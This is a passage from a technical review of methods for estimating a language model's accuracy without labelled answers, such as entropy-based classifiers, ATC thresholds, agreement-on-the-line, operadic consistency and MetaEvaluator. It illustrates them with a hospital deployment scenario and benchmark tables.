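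| Statistics | Values in the example |
|---|---|
| Maximum, mean and standard deviation of the entropies | 1.3, 0.4, 0.46 |
| 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (weight of the extremes) | 1.4, 3.1 |
| Sum of the entropies | 2.0 |
| Average, maximum and summed negative log-likelihood (NLL) | 0.22, 0.92, 1.11 |
| Geometric mean and minimum of the token probabilities, and perplexity | 0.80, 0.40, 1.25 |

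Some of the profile's statistics are redundant. The average NLL determines both the geometric mean and the perplexity, and the maximum NLL determines the minimum probability. The profile also indirectly contains the answer's length, since dividing the sum of the entropies by their mean gives the number of tokens. The profile has so many statistics because no single one was best for every model and benchmark.

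### Nine models and ten benchmarks

The test covered nine open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten science and mathematics benchmarks, ranging from the school-level problems of GSM8K to olympiad problems and graduate-level science questions. The models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a free-form final answer, which another language model compared with the reference answer. The grading model's verdicts matched human judgement in 99% of 1,000 cases.

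Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested all 385 ways to choose between one and four of the ten benchmarks. For each choice, they trained on 80% of the answers from the chosen benchmarks and estimated accuracy on all the others. They also picked two pairs in advance as realistic options. One combines GSM8K, which is easy, with OlympiadBench, which is hard. The other combines MATH and SciBench, both of middling difficulty. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points. The last two columns are medians over all training groups of that size and all types of classifier.

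| Language model | One easy, one hard | Two of middling difficulty | Any one benchmark | Any four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 9 | 20 | 6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 13 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 17 | 27 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 13 | 23 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 13 | 23 | 11 |
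| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 19 | 22 | 16 |

The easy-and-hard pair gave lower errors for every model. However, it was also the best of all 45 possible pairs, so a team that picks its own two benchmarks would probably get larger errors. Across all pairs, the median error was 9 to 21 points, depending on the model.

If the hospital's model gets about half of the questions right, a prediction with an error of 3 points is about as accurate as an estimate from 180 labelled answers. An error of 8 points is equivalent to using about 25 labelled answers, and an error of 15 points to using only 7. Before relying on the prediction, the hospital would have to check on labelled benchmarks whether its model behaves like Phi-3.5-mini or like GPT-OSS 20B.

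The benchmarks resemble each other more than the hospital's questions would resemble any of them. GSM-Symbolic, for example, consists of GSM8K questions with new names and numbers, so it is not really unseen data after training on GSM8K.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't report the error from always guessing the average training accuracy. That error would probably have been large, because the nine models' average accuracy ranged from 11% on LiveMathBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, to more than 64% on GSM8K. A 9-point error is therefore more impressive here than it would be on the MMLU subjects in Fu and colleagues' benchmark.

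### Why the mix of difficulty matters

These are some of the best and worst groups of training benchmarks, with the average accuracy of the nine models on each group and the median error on the other benchmarks:

| Training benchmarks | Average accuracy | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OlympiadBench | 64% | 8.7 points |
| GPQA, GSM8K, MatSciBench, OlympiadBench | 41% | 8.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 26% | 12.9 |
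| GPQA, LiveMathBench, MatSciBench, SciBench | 22% | 19.1 |
| GPQA, LiveMathBench | 14% | 25.9 |
| LiveMathBench | 11% | 26.9 |

Adding benchmarks doesn't help much if they are all hard. The four hard benchmarks in the fourth row gave a larger error than OlympiadBench alone, and more than twice the error of the best pair. Among groups of three benchmarks, the error was lowest when the average accuracy was between about 40% and 65%, and it rose above and below that range. Such an average can come from a mix of easy and hard benchmarks or from benchmarks that are all moderately difficult. The results for the two pairs chosen in advance suggest that the mix is what helps.

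Memoli Buffa and Del Corro attribute this to the classifier's training data. Hard benchmarks contain few confident right answers, so a classifier trained on them gives such answers too low a probability of being correct when an easy target benchmark contains many of them.

A toy example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each answer has either low or high entropy, and that on every dataset, 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones have low entropy. We train the classifier either on a hard dataset, where the language model answers 20% of the questions correctly, or on that dataset plus an equally large easy one, where it answers 80% correctly. We then apply the classifier to three new target datasets.

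| Method | Target with 20% accuracy | Target with 50% accuracy | Target with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the hard dataset | 20% | 25% | 31% |
| Classifier trained on both datasets | 42.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
| ATC fitted on both datasets | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Regression on the share of low-entropy answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |

On the hard dataset, only 43% of low-entropy answers are right, so the first classifier can't produce an estimate above 43% for any target. Training on both datasets raises this limit to 75%, but the estimates still lean towards the 50% average of the training data. ATC's estimates lean less because it counts a low-entropy answer as right instead of 75% right.

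The regression in the last row uses one number per dataset, its low-entropy share. It has only two training points, with shares of 35% and 65% and accuracies of 20% and 80%, and the line through them predicts the accuracy of all three targets exactly. The regression learns how accuracy changes from one dataset to the next, whereas the classifier learns mainly how right and wrong answers differ within the training data. With real data, a line through two points would be very unreliable, a common problem when there are few datasets.

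The example assumes that right answers look the same on every dataset, and so do wrong ones. If instead 75% of low-entropy answers and 25% of high-entropy answers are right on every dataset, and datasets differ only in the proportion of each, then averaging the classifier's probabilities gives exactly the right accuracy, while ATC overestimates the change in accuracy between datasets. For example, if 80% of a target's answers have low entropy, its accuracy is 65%, but ATC estimates 80%. Real datasets probably lie somewhere between these two cases.

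In every row of the table, the estimates rise in a straight line with the true accuracy. The estimates for Llama 3.1 8B did nearly the same when the classifier was trained on the middling pair, with a correlation of 0.98. At that correlation, the best straight-line correction would leave errors with a standard deviation a fifth as large as that of the accuracies. The hospital could combine the two designs by running the classifier on several more labelled benchmarks and fitting a line that predicts true accuracy from the classifier's averages. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro didn't test this.

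The averages of the training data probably aren't the whole explanation. Weighting the training answers so that right and wrong ones count equally would turn the first row of the toy table into the second. In the real tests, this weighting left the median error at 13 points. But half of the tested versions then recalibrated the classifier's output, which probably undid the weighting.

### The classifier and its inputs matter less

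Over all training groups and models, the median error was 11 points for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, 12 for logistic regression and 15 for a small neural network. Using the full profile of 17 numbers gave an error of 11 points, compared with 14 for the summed entropy alone. Recalibrating the output lowered the median error from 13 to 12 points. Changing the training benchmarks had a larger effect, shifting the error by as much as 10 to 15 points.

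The same was true of regressors in Hu and colleagues' AEBench, so the earlier advice to collect both easier and harder datasets applies to classifiers too.

### A single threshold usually did better

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also fitted ATC separately to each of the 17 numbers. Here are some of the median errors, in points. "All groups" covers all 385 training groups and all nine models.

| Method | All groups | One easy, one hard | Two of middling difficulty |
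|---|---|---|---|
| ATC on maximum entropy | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| ATC on summed NLL | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| ATC on summed entropy | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Random forest | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| ATC on average NLL | 17 | 15 | 22 |

ATC with a good score was more accurate overall than the random forest and depended much less on the training benchmarks. The random forest matched ATC's overall accuracy only with the best pair of training benchmarks, though it did better for some models. For Phi-3.5-mini, for example, its error was 3 points and ATC's was 6.

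The comparison is somewhat unfair to the random forest, which used only the ten statistics that describe the distribution of the entropies. It didn't use the summed entropy or the summed NLL, two of the three best scores for ATC. In the wider comparison, the median error was 14 points with those ten statistics and 11 with the full profile of 17 numbers, so a random forest given the full profile would probably have had a smaller error, but still a larger one than ATC.

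Small differences between the ATC versions mean little. ATC depends only on the order of the scores, so average NLL, perplexity and the geometric mean of the token probabilities should give the same estimates. The median error was 17 points with average NLL and perplexity but 20 with the geometric mean, so the method must have been applied differently in some way.

ATC did much better here than in Fu and colleagues' benchmark, where averaging over single-dataset thresholds and varying numbers of options probably hurt its performance. All ten benchmarks here use the same format, a worked solution with a free-form answer.

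Summing the NLL gave about half the error of averaging it, probably because the sum also reflects the answer's length. Length may have been more informative than usual because generation stopped after 2,048 tokens. A model that was still reasoning at that point hadn't given a final answer, so its long solution would normally count as wrong. A hospital that allows longer answers could find the sum less useful.

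### Good estimates from poor classifiers, and the reverse

As reported earlier, the error for a benchmark was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right from wrong answers on it. The algebra explains why. Let $z_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The error of the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}-\text{acc}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\hat P(x_i)-z_i\bigr)$$

If the predicted probabilities are calibrated and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of their average is at most $0.5/\sqrt m$, or 1.6 points for 1,000 answers. This holds even if each prediction is little better than a guess. But if the classifier's probabilities average 10 points too high on the target, the estimate will be about 10 points too high however many answers there are.

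A classifier can also separate high-accuracy datasets from low-accuracy ones without separating right answers from wrong ones within each dataset. Suppose all the answers to a history quiz have low entropy and 90% of them are right, while all the answers to a physics exam have high entropy and 30% are right. A classifier trained on both gives every history answer a 0.9 probability of being right and every physics answer 0.3. These probabilities don't identify the wrong history answers, but their average on a new quiz or exam of the same kind will be close to the true accuracy.

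The reverse failure appears in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026). The paper is about deciding which answers need human review, so it doesn't estimate dataset-level accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch trained a linear classifier on the last-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, almost entirely with questions from the SQuAD reading test. They then applied it to six other datasets and compared it with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, a score that needs no training.

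They report precision, recall and accuracy, from which we can calculate the share of answers that each score puts above 0.5. An ATC-style method would use this share as its accuracy estimate.

| Dataset | True accuracy | Classifier's AUROC | Classifier: share above 0.5 | Token probability's AUROC | Token probability: share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 73% | 0.78 | 64% | 0.68 | 83% |
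| DROP | 50% | 0.76 | 32% | 0.63 | 75% |
| DuoRC | 60% | 0.82 | 35% | 0.79 | 67% |
| RACE | 50% | 0.82 | 31% | 0.73 | 57% |
| RelationExtraction | 82% | 0.90 | 82% | 0.83 | 83% |
| TextbookQA | 62% | 0.82 | 15% | 0.74 | 60% |

The classifier separates right from wrong answers better than the token probabilities do on all six datasets, but its estimates of the share of correct answers are off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 9 for the token probabilities. On TextbookQA, it would give an estimate of 15% for a model that is right 62% of the time.

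A threshold of 0.5 suits the token probabilities better than the classifier. On new questions from the training datasets, 79% of answers had a token probability above 0.5 and 81% were right, so ATC would have set nearly the same threshold. Only 65% had a classifier score above 0.5, because Alves and Vermeersch gave right answers less weight in training, which makes the classifier underconfident. A lower threshold would raise the share of answers the classifier counts as right on every dataset, but it probably wouldn't make the estimates consistent. DuoRC and TextbookQA have nearly the same accuracy and the same AUROC, yet their shares differ by 20 points.

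All of this comes from one small model, with training data from essentially one dataset.

### Chat conversations scored by another model

Many requests to a chat system have no single right answer. For these, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used WildBench, a collection of real user requests in 11 categories. GPT-5.4 Mini scored each response from 1 to 10, and they trained a random forest to predict the score from the entropies. For each category, they trained the forest on the other ten and used it to estimate the average score of the one left out.

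Leaving out a high-scoring category lowers the average score of the ten categories left for training. An estimator that always guessed this training average would therefore have a correlation of −1 with the true scores. To correct for this, the analysis subtracted the training average from each estimate.

For four of the nine models, the estimates tracked the judge's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. With only eleven categories, even the high correlations are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for Gemma 3 4B runs from 0.37 to 0.94.

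Good results on science and mathematics didn't guarantee good results on chat. Ministral 3 3B had an error of only 7 points with the easy-and-hard pair but the worst correlation here. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro haven't found out why the signal works for some models and not others, and they recommend testing each model separately.

The useful statistics changed too. For Phi-3.5-mini, the category scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with summed entropy but 0.91 with mean entropy. Taken at face value, the correlation of 0.91 means that the judge gave higher scores to categories in which the model was less certain of its next word, the opposite of what happens with mathematics problems. One possible reason is that creative writing allows many good next words and is also easier for a small model to do well. If so, the entropy may mostly identify the type of task and might not reveal a drop in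 quality within one type.

Judges like this one tend to prefer longer responses, so the estimates might just have tracked length. To check this, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained the random forest on length alone. The correlation was 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.13 to 0.37 for the other three models with good results, so length can't explain most of the estimates' success on those three. Adding length to the entropy statistics changed the correlations by less than 0.1, but this is weaker evidence because the full profile already contains the length indirectly.

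The chat test measures only correlation with one judge. It can show that the model's worst responses are in a particular category, but not how good the responses are on an absolute scale. If the judge is biased, the estimates will have the same bias.

### Which commercial models return token probabilities?

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro present their reliance on token probabilities as an advantage because most services that run language models can return them, but services often no longer do so for the strongest commercial models.

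OpenAI's API reference, *Create a model response*, lists log probabilities as an optional output, but according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning turned off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those last two never return log probabilities. Turning reasoning off also changes the answers, so the hospital would be estimating the accuracy of the model without reasoning.

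Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In December 2025, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page still listed an option to return them for up to 20 candidate tokens per step, but the July 2026 version doesn't. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the two newer models didn't. A reply confirmed that the omission is intended for all 3.X models.

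Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty.

The most dependable way to get token probabilities is therefore to run an open-weight model. For a commercial model that returns only text, the hospital could train a classifier on the text. Alves and Vermeersch tried this, using a separate model to embed the passage, question and answer. Their classifier's average AUROC on the six new datasets was 0.73, the same as for token probabilities. Nobody has shown that averaging such a classifier's predictions gives good accuracy estimates, so the hospital would first have to test it on several labelled datasets, both easy and hard.

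## Can these signals predict the accuracy of a model that has no labelled results?

These signals can predict the model's accuracy, but only with labelled results from other data or other models. Agreement-on-the-line and MetaEvaluator use the new model's scores on other labelled data, while operadic consistency uses other models' scores on the target dataset. In their main tests, the estimates were typically off by a few percentage points. All three can work from text answers alone, so they also work for commercial models that don't return token probabilities.

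### Why the old meta-model won't do

Each estimator covered so far is built for one language model. A meta-model trained on one model's confidence scores would give wrong accuracy estimates for another, because models differ in how overconfident they are. A correction learned from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B could leave the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B about 11 points too high, going by the calibration errors that Kong and colleagues report on MMLU.

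When the hospital changes models, it can train a new meta-model on the same seen datasets without new labels. A method that transfers between language models is therefore worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources or is more accurate than this retraining.

### Agreement-on-the-line

If you test many image classifiers on familiar data and on shifted data, such as the same kinds of photograph in fog, and plot each classifier's two accuracies against each other, the points often lie close to a straight line. You could use that line to predict a new classifier's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the familiar data, but fitting the line requires labels for the shifted data.

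Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They measured how often two classifiers give the same answer, which requires no labels. When the accuracies lay on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks lay on almost the same line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{shifted}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

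The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a position on the normal distribution (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), which makes the line straighter.

Suppose the hospital has three models, a labelled medical exam and its own unlabelled questions. It first counts how often each pair of models agrees.

| Pair | Agreement on the exam | Agreement on the hospital's questions |
|---|---|---|
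| A and B | 80% | 68% |
| B and C | 75% | 62% |
| A and C | 70% | 57% |

After the probit transformation, the exam figures are 0.84, 0.67 and 0.52, and the hospital figures are 0.47, 0.31 and 0.18. The best line through these points has $a=0.92$ and $b=-0.31$. Model A scored 78% on the exam, which has a probit of 0.77. The line converts this to a probit of $0.92\times0.77-0.31=0.40$, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 66% on the hospital's questions. The same calculation gives an estimate of 63% for Model B, which scored 76% on the exam, and 55% for Model C, which scored 68%.

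Baek and colleagues call this procedure ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement rates on the shifted data. It solves for all the unknown accuracies together and needs at least three models. Here it gives the same estimates as ALine-S to the nearest percentage point.

On eight image datasets where agreement followed a line closely, ALine-D's errors averaged between 0.3 and 3.9 points. On two datasets with a weaker fit, cancer tissue images and wildlife camera photographs, the errors were 5.5 and 5.0 points. The hospital can check the fit without labels by calculating how closely the agreement rates follow a straight line. Baek and colleagues count an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 as a strong fit. The confidence-based estimates have no comparable check.

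The check can still miss a shared mistake. All three models might give the same outdated answers to questions about changed treatment guidelines, and agree as often as they do on the exam. The agreement line would then have $a=1$ and $b=0$, with a perfect fit, and the hospital would expect exam-level accuracy on questions the models mostly get wrong. The link between agreement and accuracy is an observed pattern, and Baek and colleagues have no theory that explains it. It didn't hold for random forests or several other older kinds of classifier, whose agreement rates followed a different line from their accuracies.

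The method also requires every model, including the new one, to have a score on a labelled familiar dataset, so only the target can be unlabelled.

### Question answering with fine-tuned models

Saxena and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. They took models released between 2018 and 2023 and fine-tuned them on SQuAD, where the answer is a span of text in a Wikipedia passage. They then predicted F1 scores on similar questions about newer Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They measured agreement as the F1 score between two models' answers.

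Agreement is informative only if the models make different mistakes. Lightly fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model may make nearly the same mistakes. They then agree too often on the shifted data, and the line's estimates are too high. Saxena and colleagues compared three ways of making copies of GPT-2 Medium differ. The errors below are percentages of the true score, so an error of 5% means 3 points if the true F1 is 60%.

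| What differed between the copies | Error on Amazon reviews | Error on Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights in the final layer | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Order of the training data | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Random 10% of the training data | 16.2% | 13.9% |

Different starting weights worked best. Combining models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families also worked, with errors of 1.6% to 6.3% on the four question sets. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) had errors of 4.0% to 24.4%, but it predicted exact-match scores instead of F1, so the comparison is loose. ATC did slightly better on the newer Wikipedia articles.

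In a smaller test where GPT-2 generated its answers instead of selecting a span, all three ways of varying the copies gave agreement lines close to the accuracy line. With random starting weights, the errors were 1.3 to 3.5 points, but the F1 scores were only about 25% to 29%, judging from the relative errors.

The hospital is more likely to prompt a model than to fine-tune several copies of one, and the method failed in the one test without fine-tuning. Saxena and colleagues tested checkpoints saved during the pre-training of OLMo 7B, an open model. The checkpoints' scores on familiar questions were only weakly related to their scores on shifted questions, and the same was true of their agreement rates. Checkpoints from one training run are an unusual group, so a varied set of current chat models might do better. The hospital could test this for the cost of running the models, using two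 labelled datasets and treating one as unlabelled.

### Comparing a direct answer with a step-by-step one

A single model's answers can also be compared with each other. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, asked models questions that take two steps to answer, such as which harbour contains the island where Ninja Warrior was filmed in Australia. They asked the model this question directly, then asked it where the programme was filmed, and then asked which harbour contains its answer, Cockatoo Island. The direct and step-by-step answers were both Sydney Harbour. The method is named after operads, mathematical structures that describe how operations are composed.

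The signal $s$ is the share of a dataset's questions on which the two answers match. It should rise with accuracy, because two right answers must match, while two wrong answers can differ in many ways. But a match or mismatch on a single question proves little. Llama-3.3-70B twice named "Coastal mountains" as the wettest place in Oregon, but the reference answer was the Coast Range. On another question, its direct answer, "Greek mythology", was right, but the second step led it to name a region of Greece.

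Bottman and colleagues tested twelve instruction-tuned models, with sizes from 4 to 671 billion parameters where these are public, on four datasets of 403 to 625 questions. For each dataset, they left out one model and fitted a line to the other eleven:

$$\text{acc}\approx a\,s+b$$

They then used the line to predict the accuracy of the model they had left out. For comparison, they did the same with self-consistency, the average agreement among ten sampled answers with written reasoning. Errors are in percentage points.

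| Dataset | Direct against step-by-step: average error | Largest error | Self-consistency: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| MuSiQue | 2.3 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| StrategyQA | 2.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| DROP | 4.7 | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| All four | 3.0 | 13.1 | 4.6 |

The advantage over self-consistency comes entirely from MuSiQue and StrategyQA. The new signal also takes less compute, because it uses three short answers per question instead of ten long ones.

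Bottman and colleagues don't report the error from using the average accuracy of the other eleven models as the guess. Their $R^2$ values of 0.74 to 0.88 imply that this error would have been roughly 5 to 8 points, so the signal cut it by about half or slightly more.

Some of the correlation between the signal and accuracy may come from the scoring. The same rule decides whether two answers match and whether an answer is correct, so a model with an awkward answering style can lose points for both matching and correctness. When another language model judged correctness instead, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 over the four datasets, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 under the original rule. The correlation persisted on all four datasets but was weaker on at least one.

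The same experiments give another reason not to reuse a meta-model for a new language model. Bottman and colleagues asked nine of the models whether their own answers were correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". Models with a higher average probability were not reliably more accurate. Across models, the correlations between this average and accuracy ranged from −0.42 to 0.21, and none was statistically significant.

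### When would this save any labelling?

To fit each line, Bottman and colleagues used the dataset's answer key to calculate the accuracies of eleven models on that dataset. They could have scored the twelfth model directly with the same key, using one answer per question instead of three and with no estimation error. The method doesn't use labels to score the new model, but it still requires a labelled dataset.

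The method could be useful if the hospital has the questions and other models' scores but not the answer key, for example because a benchmark's organisers keep it secret. It could also help if specialists have to grade each model's free-text answers by hand, so there is no reusable key. But fitting the line would then require 5,500 grades, 500 for each of eleven models. Grading about 180 answers from a new model with 50% accuracy would give the same 3-point error as the line, so the hospital would have to assess about thirty new models before the line saved more grading than it required.

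If the hospital already has grades for an older model, it would do better to reuse them wherever the new model gives the same answer. Suppose the specialists have graded all 1,000 of the older model's answers, and the new model gives the same answer to 800 of the questions. Only the other 200 answers are ungraded, and grading a random sample of 30 of them would estimate their accuracy to within about 7 points on average. Because those 200 answers are a fifth of the total, the error in the overall accuracy would be only about 1.5 points.

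If the target had no labels at all, the hospital would have to fit the line on one dataset and use it on another. Bottman and colleagues fitted a separate line for each dataset and report no results for this. Their four datasets also came with human-written steps for every question, and the hospital would have to write these steps for its own questions. For five reasoning models, they extracted the steps automatically from the written reasoning, but they used these only to judge single answers. The method applies only to questions that can be split into two steps.

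### MetaEvaluator

*Learning to Evaluate* presents MetaEvaluator, which uses one regression for many models. The tests cover image classifiers and language models that translate questions into database queries, but not ordinary question answering.

The regression is a small neural network $g$ with two inputs:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=g(\text{SD},\,c_m)$$

The shift descriptor SD consists of three measures of how far the target data are from the model's training data. The context vector $c_m$ is a list of 512 numbers that represents model $m$. Training on a pool of reference models sets the network's weights. For a new model, the weights stay fixed and three small adjustment steps fit only the context vector, so adding a model takes one or two minutes.

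For five open-weight language models outside the pool, the average error was 3.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the best alternative. Another alternative averaged the new model's own scores on the most similar labelled datasets and was off by 10.2 points. This is much like a nearest-neighbour meta-model trained for that model alone, so the result is some evidence that using other models' results can improve on testing only the new model on the seen datasets. However, this alternative measures similarity by distance between datasets, and a meta-model that uses confidence scores might do better.

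For five models treated as black boxes, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the error was 4.7 points. A separate text encoder represented these models' written outputs. The shift descriptor still requires a comparison with the model's training data, and it isn't clear what was used instead for commercial models whose training data are secret. The results tables may also contain mistakes, since one average for the image classifiers is higher than all five figures it summarises.

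The reference pool has to resemble the new model. The error was 3.1 points when the pool covered at least three-quarters of the architectures in the test, but 7.5 when it covered less than a quarter.

MetaEvaluator also needs the new model's scores on labelled data, because the adjustment steps fit the context vector to those scores. For database queries, 3.4 million synthetic labelled examples cost only an estimated $490. The generator writes a query first and then a question to match it, so each question already has a correct answer. A hospital can't produce reliable medical answers this way and would have to use existing exams and other benchmarks with answer keys.
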